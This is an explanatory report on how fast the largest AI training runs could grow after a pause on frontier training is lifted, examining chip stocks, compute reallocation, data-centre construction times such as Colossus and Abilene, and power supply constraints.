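# Physical limits on how fast training scale can jump after an AI pause is lifted

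## Training compute, pauses and the question of a leap or a ramp

Developers train an AI model by passing large amounts of text, images or other data through a network of adjustable numbers and correcting those numbers a little at a time, until the network does its task well. A training run is the continuous computation that produces one model, or one main stage of it. For large language models, which power chatbots and coding agents, the long first stage, pretraining, produces a general base model. Post-training then improves the base model, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward signal when it succeeds.

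The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Several proposals would halt that growth for some years, by law or by treaty. Chip designers and data-centre builders may keep working during the halt, so developers could end it with far more computing power than their last models needed. The largest run might then jump straight to the size it would have reached without the halt, climb there slowly, or never get there. Much depends on how many chips are running, how much electricity reaches them, how many of them can work on one model, and how many months the training takes.

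### How large a training run is

The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer chip. A run's size is the total number of FLOP that go into the final version of the model, so failed attempts and small experiments stay out of the count. (FLOP per second is something else, the speed of a chip.)

Models trained on more compute perform better and have more advanced capabilities, according to *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* by Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps the main public databases on the subject. The link is close enough that Epoch AI sometimes infers an undisclosed run size from a model's test scores. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to those databases, scores follow compute predictably within one family of models and less predictably where data and methods differ. So a tenfold larger run is good evidence of a better model, but developers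 can also improve a model without a larger run.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. Fivefold growth means a doubling every 5.2 months, or 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year. *Trends in AI* lists xAI's Grok 4, at roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest run with a known size. The no-pause trend is the path that the size of the largest run would have followed without a pause.

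Four quantities multiply to give the size of any run:

**run size = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × seconds**

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, and Epoch AI puts typical utilisation in large runs at 30–50%. Its worked example is ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI trained in 2020 with about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100, the equivalent of 250 chips for ten days. The V100 has a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP per second. At 30% utilisation and 86,400 seconds per day, the run used 2,500 × 1.25 × 10^14 × 0.3 × 86,400, or 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Training Grok 4 took about 60,000 times as much compute.

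Because the four quantities multiply, a developer can spread an increase in training compute across them. A run can be made ten times larger by using four times as many chips, each twice as fast, for 25% longer. But a shortfall in any one quantity shrinks the whole run. If the developer can use only half the new chips, the run is half as large, however fast the chips are.

A chip's peak speed is higher when it works with lower-precision numbers, but Epoch AI counts every operation the same regardless of format. A developer can therefore raise the FLOP count by switching to a lower-precision format, without a matching improvement in the model.

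A company's or country's compute stock is all the AI chips it has installed, powered and running. A cluster is a group of chips connected closely enough to work on one training run. Usable compute is the part of the stock that can be joined in a single run, and the total stock can be many times larger.

### What a pause stops and what it leaves running

A pause is a rule or agreement that temporarily stops either training runs above some size, measured in FLOP, or capability research. A halt to capability research goes further than a size limit, which still allows smaller runs. *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting and policy group, describes a halt in which companies could do no frontier training. They would have to use all their compute for inference (running finished models) for outside customers, and leave idle whatever they could not use that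 way. They could still make inference more efficient, and the group warns that they might also stockpile training data.

Neither kind of pause removes any chips. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a developer that divides the same hardware among serving customers, capability research and safety research. Gan assumes that the installed total doubles every six months, however the developer uses it. Epoch AI reports that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is currently growing 2.5-fold a year, and that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more performance each year. A serious pause might slow both, since people buy the chips partly for training.

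These rates are lower than the fivefold yearly growth of training runs. Over three years, fivefold growth multiplies the largest run by 125, while better chips at the same spending multiply it by only 3.3. Developers have stayed on the trend by also buying more chips and training for longer, so the rest of the 125-fold increase has to come from those two sources. The target is uncertain, because Epoch AI's interval of fourfold to sixfold growth a year gives an increase of anywhere from 64-fold to 216-fold after three years. Some proposed pauses are longer. In Plan A, an AI Futures Project scenario that Gan analyses, the United States and China pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. Epoch AI expects present trends to hold through 2030, so the no-pause trend for 2035 to 2040 is little more than an extrapolation.

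Lifting is the date on which the pause ends and larger runs are allowed, whether or not anyone planned it. A limit can end because a condition is met, a government fails to renew it, a legislature repeals it, a court strikes it down, or fear of a rival's progress leads to its removal. How the limit is lifted matters as much as when. If a regulator raises it a little each year, the legal limit mostly determines how fast runs grow, not the hardware. Physical limits become the main constraint only if the lifting is sudden.

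### The meanings of "overhang"

People who worry about a jump after a pause usually speak of a "compute overhang" or "hardware overhang", but Zach Stein-Perlman (2023), in *Taboo "compute overhang"*, found no agreed definition. When he asked friends what it meant, the most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. He thought this concept was useless because the hardware needed depends on how good the methods are.

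*Hardware overhang* (2018), an entry in the wiki of the forecasting group AI Impacts, uses the term in an older sense. It describes a world that already has enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems when somebody first writes the software for one, so a great many could exist as soon as the first does. Training a model takes far more hardware than running it. A reader commenting on Stein-Perlman's work guessed that GPT-4 needed about 10,000 chips to train and about eight to run.

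The term can also refer to new algorithms that use existing computers far more efficiently than the old ones did, as in LessWrong's *Computing Overhang*, a reference page on a discussion site. The page's example is a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000.

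Both are worth worrying about, but neither concerns how large the next training run can be. From here on, overhang means the amount by which developers could quickly enlarge their training runs if they were allowed to. This is close to the definition Stein-Perlman recommends, and it is naturally measured in orders of magnitude. He adds that overhang depends on how much hardware a developer is using and how much it could use if it wanted, rather than on the world's total supply. A country can have a large stock of compute and a small overhang if its chips sit in scattered buildings with low-bandwidth connections between them.

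### Catching up or resuming

*Cruxes for overhang* (Stein-Perlman, AI Impacts, 2023) describes two deliberately crude models of what follows a pause. In the catch-up model, a developer returns to an underlying curve of progress as soon as the pause ends. In the resume model, the developer starts again from where it stopped and grows at the old rate, so a three-year pause delays everything by three years.

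Suppose the last run before a three-year pause has size 1 and the trend is fivefold growth a year. Under the catch-up model, the first run after the pause is lifted has size 125. Under the resume model, the largest run has size 5 a year after lifting and reaches 125 only after three years. Without a pause, the largest run would by then have exceeded 15,000, so the resume model stays permanently behind the no-pause trend by a factor of 125.

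Stein-Perlman expects the truth to lie somewhere between the two but says he does not know where. His graph plots either the largest training run or capability against time. The default curve rises without interruption, while the others go flat when the pause begins. With a near-full overhang, the curve rises sharply when the pause is lifted and nearly rejoins the default. With no overhang, it resumes its old slope and stays well below the default, parallel to it. With some overhang, it closes part of the gap.

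He doubts that developers would fully catch up, mostly because they learn from earlier training runs. A run of 10^28 FLOP, about twenty times the training compute of Grok 4, would go better for a developer that had done a 10^27 FLOP run a year earlier, though he cannot say how much better. A pause also interrupts feedback loops in which new models bring in revenue and investment, attract researchers, speed up research and generate useful data. The no-pause trend includes these effects, which a developer coming out of a pause would have missed.

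*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an intermediate case, in which a developer needs 18 months at full speed to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that beats top human experts at nearly everything. Research capacity doubles every twelve months, so the research done by month t is proportional to 2^(t/12) − 1, and the developer needs 2^(18/12) − 1, or 1.83 units, in total. A pause over the first twelve months forgoes 2^(12/12) − 1, or one unit, which the developer has to make up later. It therefore finishes when 2^(t/12) − 1 reaches 2.83, at about month 23. The twelve-month pause delays the developer by only five months because it restarts with more compute and passes every later stage faster than it would have without the pause.

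Gan's curve shows neither catch-up nor pure resumption, which fits Stein-Perlman's expectation. But it should not settle anyone's estimate, because the model tracks capability rather than the size of training runs, and it assumes the developer can use all its added compute on the day the pause ends. It leaves out the time needed to wire up a cluster, finish a long run, and find out why a run far larger than the last one keeps failing.

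A leap means that the largest run returns to the no-pause trend in the first round of training after the pause is lifted. A ramp means that the largest run grows over several rounds of building and training, whether or not it ever regains the trend. The resume model gives a ramp, and so does a full recovery that takes four years. A ramp can also begin with a large jump. If the first run after a three-year pause is 20 times the size of the last one before it, it still falls short of the trend by a factor of six. The shortfall is larger if the run takes long, because the trend rises by another factor of 2.2 in six months. The labels "leap" and "ramp" are therefore not very informative without the size of the first run and the date it finishes.

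The speed of the jump matters because people need time with each new level of capability to learn what it does. If two years' worth of progress is spread over two years, researchers can study a series of models, and governments, standard-setters and auditors have a chance to respond to each. A single jump after a two-year standstill leaves them with only the last model. Stein-Perlman thinks time is most valuable close to the point where models become very dangerous, because the models available to study are then the most informative. The AI Futures Project also cares most about slowing down late, and it calls the unused compute that builds up under an international agreement "dry tinder" for a very fast advance once the agreement dissolves. In Gan's main calculation, by contrast, the danger of advancing depends on how far capability moves, not how fast, and an early pause lowers total risk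 even though the developer speeds up afterwards. Gan notes that this result could reverse if danger rises more than proportionally with speed. Whether overhang makes pausing a bad idea is a separate question, but it is hard to debate sensibly without some idea of how large and fast the jump could be.

### From standing compute to a model in use

An estimate starts with the compute ready to use on the day the pause is lifted, which depends on what the pause stopped. It then adds the capacity developers can build and power afterwards, allowing for the lead time between deciding to add capacity and running it. Epoch AI puts construction time for the largest sites at about two years. The size of a run also depends on the share of the chips it can use and the number of months it lasts. A run many times larger than any before it may fail or waste much of its compute, so developers may train an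 intermediate size first. The last step is to add the time for testing before the model goes to customers or to the developer's own staff.

Some of these steps determine the size of the training run, and others determine when it finishes. The length of the run affects both. Once the pause is lifted, a developer can start immediately with the chips it has and finish early with a smaller model, train for longer, or wait for a bigger cluster. Each choice results in a different run size and finish date.

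## Finding out what the pause stopped and what compute stands ready

The estimate starts with a list of what the pause stopped and what kept growing while it lasted. A ban on large training runs lets factories keep adding to the stock of chips, which a production quota would limit. After three years, the ban could easily leave more than ten times as much compute as the quota.

### Four kinds of pause

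*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requiring official approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times the upper limit. People could keep using today's AI, and inspectors would track new chips as factories made them, so data-centre companies could keep building for customers. When the pause was lifted, the stock of chips would be as large as those customers had been willing to pay for. Research teams would have kept training small models, but nobody would have recent experience of a large run.

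An order to use all compute to serve customers goes further. It is the first of four options in the AI Futures Project's August 2026 proposal, and the group sees it as a stopgap. Chips keep running and new ones can still arrive, but when the pause is lifted, almost every working chip is serving customers. To train without disrupting them, a developer can use only the compute it had to leave idle.

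Probably little compute would sit idle at first. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, was growing about tenfold a year in mid-2026, while the supply from the world's chips was growing three- to fourfold. But some of that demand presumably came from people trying better models, and a pause would stop those from arriving. After several years without a new model, both idle chips and a slowdown in building new capacity would be more plausible.

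The AI Futures Project's second option is milder. Companies would have to spend at least, say, 70% of their compute on outside customers and 25% on published safety research, leaving at most 5% for improving capabilities. The group assumes that the safety research would also advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% of compute on them would. If a government dropped these minimums and a company then devoted half its compute to capability research, that research would have ten times as much compute as before, even if the company added no chips.

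The third option limits which models companies can use for AI research, perhaps to those that finished training at least nine months earlier, but doesn't take away any compute. The fourth caps risk, as judged by outside assessors, at a level such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. What a company has ready when that cap is lifted depends on what the assessors allowed it to do.

An international pause could leave chips that can't start training immediately when it ends. The AI Futures Project thinks that without preparation, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a time. With preparation, companies could refit data centres so that they only run finished models. An estimate of how fast training can scale up has to include the time needed to restart the chips or undo the refit.

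A third kind of pause restricts hardware. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) lists possible tools, including production quotas, export controls and locks inside the chips. Under a strict quota, the stock of chips at the end of the pause is roughly the one that existed at the start, but older. Locks leave a larger stock, but developers can't use it for a large training run until someone unlocks the chips. A limit often used in such proposals is 10^20 FLOP per second for a single cluster, or about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at the 16-bit precision common in training.

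If a pause freezes data centres but not chips, computing capacity can still grow, because owners can put newer chips into old buildings. Based on the power figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), a gigawatt runs about 690,000 H100s. It runs fewer of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, but each is 2.5 times as fast, so their combined capacity equals that of 1.2 million H100s. Replacing every H100 with GB200s on the same power supply would therefore raise computing capacity by about three-quarters.

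The last kind of pause is one a company imposes on itself. How far it can scale up afterward depends on how much compute it still controls when it restarts, and hardly at all on the world's stock. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute, some of it on short terms. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes two agreements with SpaceX, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, that can end on 90 days' notice. A company that stopped training and lost its customers to better models might have to give up capacity like that, and a rival could rent it. If the company kept its customers, it could restart with more compute than it had when it stopped.

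### Counting the chips that run

The count should include only chips that are running on the day the pause is lifted, not chips without power, buildings without chips, or chips on order. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which compares an AI chip's 8-bit speed with the H100's 1,979 trillion operations per second.

The gap between delivered and running chips is large. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running if chips take one quarter from sale to operation, and about 12 million if they take two, so between a fifth and two-fifths of the AI compute sold by then was not yet running.

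These figures come from an assumed delay rather than an inspection of warehouses. They don't separate chips that lacked power from chips in transit, in server factories or in racks that technicians were still wiring up. In May 2025 the cloud company CoreWeave said installation took it about three months, and by the end of that year it said "within weeks". The wait for power may be much longer than installation at one site and absent at another, so an estimator should ask about particular sites.

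The gap between chips sold and chips running is bigger when the stock grows fast, because more of the chips are new. If the stock triples every year, a three-month delay between sale and operation leaves about 24% of the chips sold not yet running. If it grows 1.5-fold a year, the same delay leaves about 10%. A long pause that slows chip sales therefore gives installers time to catch up, and the total sold becomes a better guide to the total running.

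Counting planned buildings as available compute can cause a larger error. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million H100e. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be capable of over 225 GPT-4-scale training runs a month by the end of 2027. If a pause ended today, the unfinished parts of these sites would add nothing to the first run.

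Companies often announce the size of a site in gigawatts, which can also mislead. The figure may mean the power that reaches the computing equipment or the power for the whole facility, including cooling. The second is 1.1 to 1.7 times the first, so a site announced as one gigawatt may have as little as 0.6 gigawatts for its computers.

Orders are the least reliable guide. Forlini (2026) covered Anthropic's late-2026 stock-market filings in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) counts $321.4 billion of leases that Anthropic had signed by 30 June but that had not yet started. Anthropic's total compute bill for the first half of the year was $8.9 billion.

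Much of the rest is years away, and some of it may never arrive. Cape Fear Advisors counts $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments that either depend on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals, or can be terminated. Anthropic expects only $4.3 billion of that, or 2%, to fall due by the end of September 2027.

Spending by data centre owners has the same weakness. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), the largest cloud companies were on course for nearly $700 billion of capital spending in 2026, part of which pays for future leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems.

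During a pause of several years, some of the chips on order will start running, and buyers will cancel other orders. The count therefore has to cover the compute available on the day the pause is lifted, because a list of contracts from the start of the pause will be out of date.

### What developers have now

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates all the compute that each of five leading developers uses for research, training and serving customers.

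| Developer | Stock, December 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI's figure is the best supported. The company disclosed its power capacity, and Epoch AI converted it to chips by assuming that OpenAI rents Nvidia chips in the same mix that Nvidia sold a short time earlier. A second method, based on OpenAI's spending and the hourly price of chips, gives 1.64 million. The Google and Meta figures are weaker because both companies divide their chips between AI research and other work, such as choosing which advertisements to show.

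The table is a year old, and these stocks grow fast. Some forecasters cited by Epoch AI in May 2026 expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of the year. With newer chips, that would be roughly another fourfold increase in computing capacity, or about 7 million H100e for OpenAI.

The size of the largest training run is harder to establish. Grok 4 held the public record in September 2025, when RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asked forecasters whether anyone would reach 10^27 FLOP by June 2027. Developers now seldom disclose run sizes, so the record is best treated as a minimum. If the largest run grew fivefold a year from that record, it would reach nearly 4 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026. A run that size would use about a sixth of OpenAI's forecast compute stock for 100 days, so the figure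 is at least plausible.

A larger stock of compute doesn't automatically lead to larger training runs. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* estimates that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, yet GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. OpenAI was getting more out of post-training at the time, and it was in a hurry.

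### Growth in dollars and growth in compute

People often quote growth in spending as if it were growth in computing capacity. OpenAI's figures for 2024 and 2025 show how far apart they can be. Its spending on rented compute rose from $6.8 billion to $16.3 billion, or 2.4-fold. Its power capacity rose from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts, or 3.2-fold, and its computing capacity from about 386,000 to 1.74 million H100e, or 4.5-fold. Newer chips do more work per dollar and per watt. (Part of the difference is timing, since the spending figures cover whole years and the other two describe the last day of each.)

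Growth in spending can also overstate growth in compute, because some of the extra money may go to higher prices. Hourly prices for AI chips rose about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic pays a large premium to rent SpaceXAI's Colossus 1. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, but neither figure measures growth in chips.

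Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of compute tripled in 2025, and its November 2026 update puts the latest year's growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold. The leading developers have grown faster by taking a larger share of the total, but they can't do that for long. If two companies together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs every year while the total triples, they hold about 80% within five years. After that, they can grow only about as fast as the total.

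OpenAI seems to expect compute growth to slow. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) converts the company's spending projections into FLOP and finds that growth slows from about 2028. If a pause began around then, the no-pause trend used for comparison would be less steep, and a returning developer would have less compute to rent from others.

### Moving compute from customers and experiments

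A developer can enlarge its first run without new chips by moving existing ones from other work. The most detailed account of where compute goes is Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's spending in 2024, though the figures are now old. OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on serving customers and $5 billion on research and development. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that the final runs of released models took 9.6% of that $5 billion, or about 7% of the combined total. The rest of the research and development money went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

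Two smaller Chinese companies show the same pattern as OpenAI. Denain and Wu find shares of 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. More recent figures show only the broader split between research and serving customers. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between the two in 2025. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers.

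Even with all of a developer's chips, a flagship run could grow on day one by less than the fourteenfold that the 7% share suggests, because the 7% covers a whole year of spending and a flagship run uses many chips for only part of the year. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for three to five and a half months in the middle of 2024. OpenAI had very roughly 200,000 H100e at the time, so the run used between a fifth and a half of the company's chips while it lasted. Using all of them would have made the run two to five times larger. Denain and Wu add that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so the final runs' share of actual FLOP was higher than their share of spending.

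The table below shows what OpenAI's stock of chips at the end of 2025 could have produced in 100 days, at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation. It assumes all the chips could work together and uses the even split between research and customers.

| Share of stock | Run size (FLOP) | Compared with Grok 4 | What OpenAI gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 × 10^26 | 1.2 times | A fifth of its research compute |
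| 25% | 1.5 × 10^27 | 3 times | Half of its research compute |
| 50% | 3 × 10^27 | 6 times | All other research |
| 100% | 6 × 10^27 | 12 times | All other research and all customers |

The last row is included only for completeness, since OpenAI had around a billion customers, whose payments help cover the rent on the chips. Even the split in the third row is implausible for more than a few weeks, because a developer coming out of a pause would badly need its experiments. It would have years of untested ideas and no recent large run to learn from. It could preserve some experiments by taking chips from customers instead, but taking a quarter of the stock would halve what customers were using. They would get slower answers, tighter limits or higher prices, and many would switch to a competitor if one had the capacity.

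Cloud companies run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, on chips that the developers may have no power to switch to research. According to Epoch AI, estimates of the two developers' compute stocks change by around 10–25% depending on whether they include these chips.

A developer can also rent chips that are already running for someone else. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70% of the world's AI compute, and all but Meta rent out part of theirs. Through its deal for Colossus 1, Anthropic got a working site of about 300,000 H100e, equal to a quarter of its stock at the end of 2025, without waiting for construction. But after a general pause, several developers would be bidding at once, and renting wouldn't add to the world's total compute.

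The kind of pause matters much more than reallocation. Suppose a developer used a quarter of its chips for its last large run before the pause and uses half of them for its first run three years later. If its stock of compute grew 2.6-fold a year throughout, it has 17.6 times as much compute, and the new run can be about 35 times as large as the old one. That is less than a third of the 125-fold increase on the no-pause trend. If the stock was frozen, the new run can be only twice as large as the old one. If the developer was ordered to use its chips only to serve customers, the 35-fold run is possible in principle, but unless chips were idle, it would have to take half of its customers' compute on the first day.

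## Building and powering new clusters

Once a developer is using all its existing chips, its training runs can grow only as fast as new capacity starts up. A developer that rents a finished site may wait less than a month. Recent campuses of about a gigawatt took 15 to 29 months from the first work on site, and a new chip factory takes four years or more.

### From decision to running cluster

A new cluster needs money, land, permits, chips, a building, cooling, electricity and a network, and much of this work can overlap. A developer can order chips and turbines while builders pour the foundations, and can apply for permits before it has funding. Other steps must happen in order. Technicians can't install racks of chips until the building has a roof, and can't run the racks until cooling and power are working. Then they have to connect the chips into one network, test it and replace faulty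 parts.

Epoch AI uses satellite images to estimate when data centers start operating. It assumes that a site starts 150 days after its roof is finished, or later if cooling or power is still missing by then. At the first site of OpenAI's Stargate project, in Abilene, Texas, the first racks arrived in June 2025 and the first building was fully running in late September.

The steps overlap, so adding up their durations greatly overstates the lead time. The finish date depends on the chain of steps that ends last, which lately has often been the power supply. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* describes xAI's second Memphis site in early September 2025 with 121 chillers and a battery facility in place but several gas turbines not fully connected. The first cluster started up around mid-October, when the turbines looked connected, so delivering the chips earlier would probably not have moved the start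 date.

### Lead times by scale

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated how long developers wait for compute at different levels of investment.

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | Half a year |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre with a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
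| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI estimates that building a very large data centre takes one to three years, excluding the power plant. It leans towards the low end because builders put up such sites in phases and can work on several buildings at once.

Epoch AI infers from these figures that, as a rule of thumb, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. Investors then have to wait longer to see whether one expansion paid off before they decide on the next. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's growth rate at the time would have led to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, and that longer lead times would push that to about 2035.

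Epoch AI is unsure how large the effect is. It says lead times might plausibly grow by only four months per tenfold increase "instead of 8 months", though elsewhere it gives a year rather than eight months. It also has little evidence on how much time a developer can save by spending more. The rule covers a developer's whole compute stock, so training runs could keep growing quickly for a year or two if developers gave them a larger share of it.

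The first row of the table is out of date. When Anthropic announced its deal for Colossus 1 on 6 May 2026, it expected to have the whole site within the month. A developer can therefore rent at almost any scale with hardly any delay if someone else has already built the site and is willing to rent it out.

### Colossus, the fast case

xAI, now part of SpaceX, built Colossus 1 in 122 days according to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its share sale. The company compares this with an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100-megawatt data centre on empty land. Satellite images roughly support the count. In Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, work starts on 24 April 2024 and 100,000 H100s are running by 2 September, 131 days later.

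But xAI started with a disused Electrolux factory, so it already had a building, road access and an industrial electricity connection. *The Factory That Changed Everything*, a history of the site's infrastructure, dates the purchase to December 2023, nine months before the cluster started. Chips were no obstacle either. Lockwood, who keeps technical notes on supercomputers, cites Nvidia's figure of 19 days from the arrival of the first rack to the start of training.

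The factory's electricity connection supplied 8 megawatts according to *The Factory That Changed Everything*, or 15 according to R&D World, but the first 100,000 chips needed about 139. xAI built its own substation in 97 days for $24 million. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal company that runs the regional grid, did not approve 150 megawatts until November 2024, two months after the cluster started. Until then xAI relied heavily on gas turbines brought in on trailers. The original permit covered 15 turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 at the peak, according to *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects.

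Expansion went more slowly. xAI says it doubled the cluster to 200,000 chips in another 92 days. Epoch AI first counts 200,000 in mid-February 2025, 168 days after the first 100,000, though the chips may already have been running for some time.

Colossus 2 is the better test of whether this speed carries over to a gigawatt. SpaceX says the first cluster there took 91 days, but that can't include all the preparation. Land clearing began at the end of February 2025, and Epoch AI dates the first cluster to October, almost eight months later. SpaceX probably started counting around mid-July, 91 days before Epoch AI's date. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) mentions a post by Elon Musk that showed racks in the building that month.

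xAI was fast even at eight months. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues found that it installed about 200 megawatts of cooling in six months, while OpenAI's partners took 15 months. By June 2026, less than 16 months after land clearing, the site could supply 946 megawatts to its computers. xAI had largely kept up its earlier speed, but it again had a head start, because it had bought a warehouse of a million square feet and a former power plant just across the Mississippi border that still had its high-voltage lines.

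### Gigawatt campuses

Abilene is closer to an ordinary build, although it too started with some power, from a 200-megawatt substation dating from 2022. The table compares it with the two Memphis sites, using building-by-building dates from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* and its pages on Colossus. The figures cover power for computing equipment and exclude cooling.

| Site | Work began | First large cluster | Later stages |
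|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | April 2024 | 139 MW after 4 months | 278 MW after 10 months, 340 MW after 15 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | 239 MW after 8 months | 490 MW after 13 months, 946 MW after 15½ |
| Abilene | May 2024 | 103 MW after 16 months | 412 MW after 24 months, 824 MW after 29 |

Amazon's campus for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, falls in between, at roughly a year and a half to two years from the start of construction to one gigawatt. According to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, construction begins at about the same time as at Abilene, the first 500 megawatts are ready in June 2025, and the site passes one gigawatt in March 2026.

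Of these gigawatt sites, only Abilene took as long as the two to three years in Epoch AI's table, though all of them fit the wider range of one to three years. These times count only from the start of construction, so a developer that still has to find land, arrange power and raise money should expect to add months, or years if the grid connection is slow.

Epoch AI's rule of a year per tenfold increase also holds up fairly well. Measured from the start of construction, Colossus 2 took about 11 months longer to reach 1.1 million H100e than Colossus 1 took to reach 100,000. Abilene took 13 months to grow eightfold, from 127,000 H100e to just over a million. SynMax, which sells satellite data on construction, disagrees, finding that very large campuses no longer carry a greater risk of slow completion than midsize ones and often finish sooner, thanks to prefabricated power equipment and temporary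 power. However, SynMax's data start when construction does, and larger campuses may still take longer before then, while the developer is looking for a gigawatt of electricity.

Epoch AI now estimates the power capacity of Colossus 2 at 1,246 megawatts, New Carlisle at 1,037 and Abilene at 824. About 80% of the estimates in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* fall within a factor of 1.4 of the actual capacity. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

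According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is growth of about 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the doubling time for power at ten months. Newer chips explain much of the difference. Both rates are well below the fivefold annual growth of the largest training runs. A developer that came out of a pause behind the trend and could use only its largest site would never catch up at this pace of construction.

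### Getting power to the site

The United States has enough electricity overall for AI data centres, but getting a gigawatt to one place is difficult. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* projects that American AI data centres will need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027, and 30 gigawatts is about 5% of the country's generating capacity.

A developer normally asks the local utility for a connection. The utility studies whether its lines and power plants can handle the extra load. Anything missing, including a substation, must then be built. The substation's transformers lower the transmission voltage to a level the site can use. They are large and built to order, so a finished building can sit unused until they arrive.

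Requests for grid connections have soared. Cleanview reports that the wait in Northern Virginia, the largest data-centre market, grew from two years to as much as seven between 2022 and 2024. Ohio's biggest utility temporarily stopped taking requests. Memphis was faster, but xAI still had to wait. By May 2025 the company had asked for a second 150 megawatts at Colossus 1, and the Tennessee Valley Authority's board approved it in February 2026, at least nine months later. For Colossus 2, the city utility was studying options between 260 megawatts and 1.1 gigawatts in May 2025, but the site still had no grid power a year later.

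Many developers therefore build their own power plants. The most efficient gas plants are combined-cycle, meaning they also use the gas turbine's exhaust heat to drive a steam turbine. Cleanview reports that the wait for those turbines has reached seven years because the three main manufacturers were hurt when an earlier boom ended and don't plan to expand much. Crusoe, which built Abilene, bought turbines derived from jet engines instead. Another of OpenAI's partners ordered more than 670 piston engines for a second Texas site, and a third plans to use 2.45 gigawatts of fuel cells in New Mexico. The waiting lists for these substitutes grow as they become more popular.

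On-site power is expensive and can be unreliable. An empty data-centre building with its power connection typically costs $9–11 billion per gigawatt. Crusoe's chief executive gave a figure of $19.2 billion including the gas plants. During its first winter, Abilene went offline for days at a time because of trouble with power and cooling equipment. New Carlisle, which draws on the grid, passed a gigawatt well before Abilene did.

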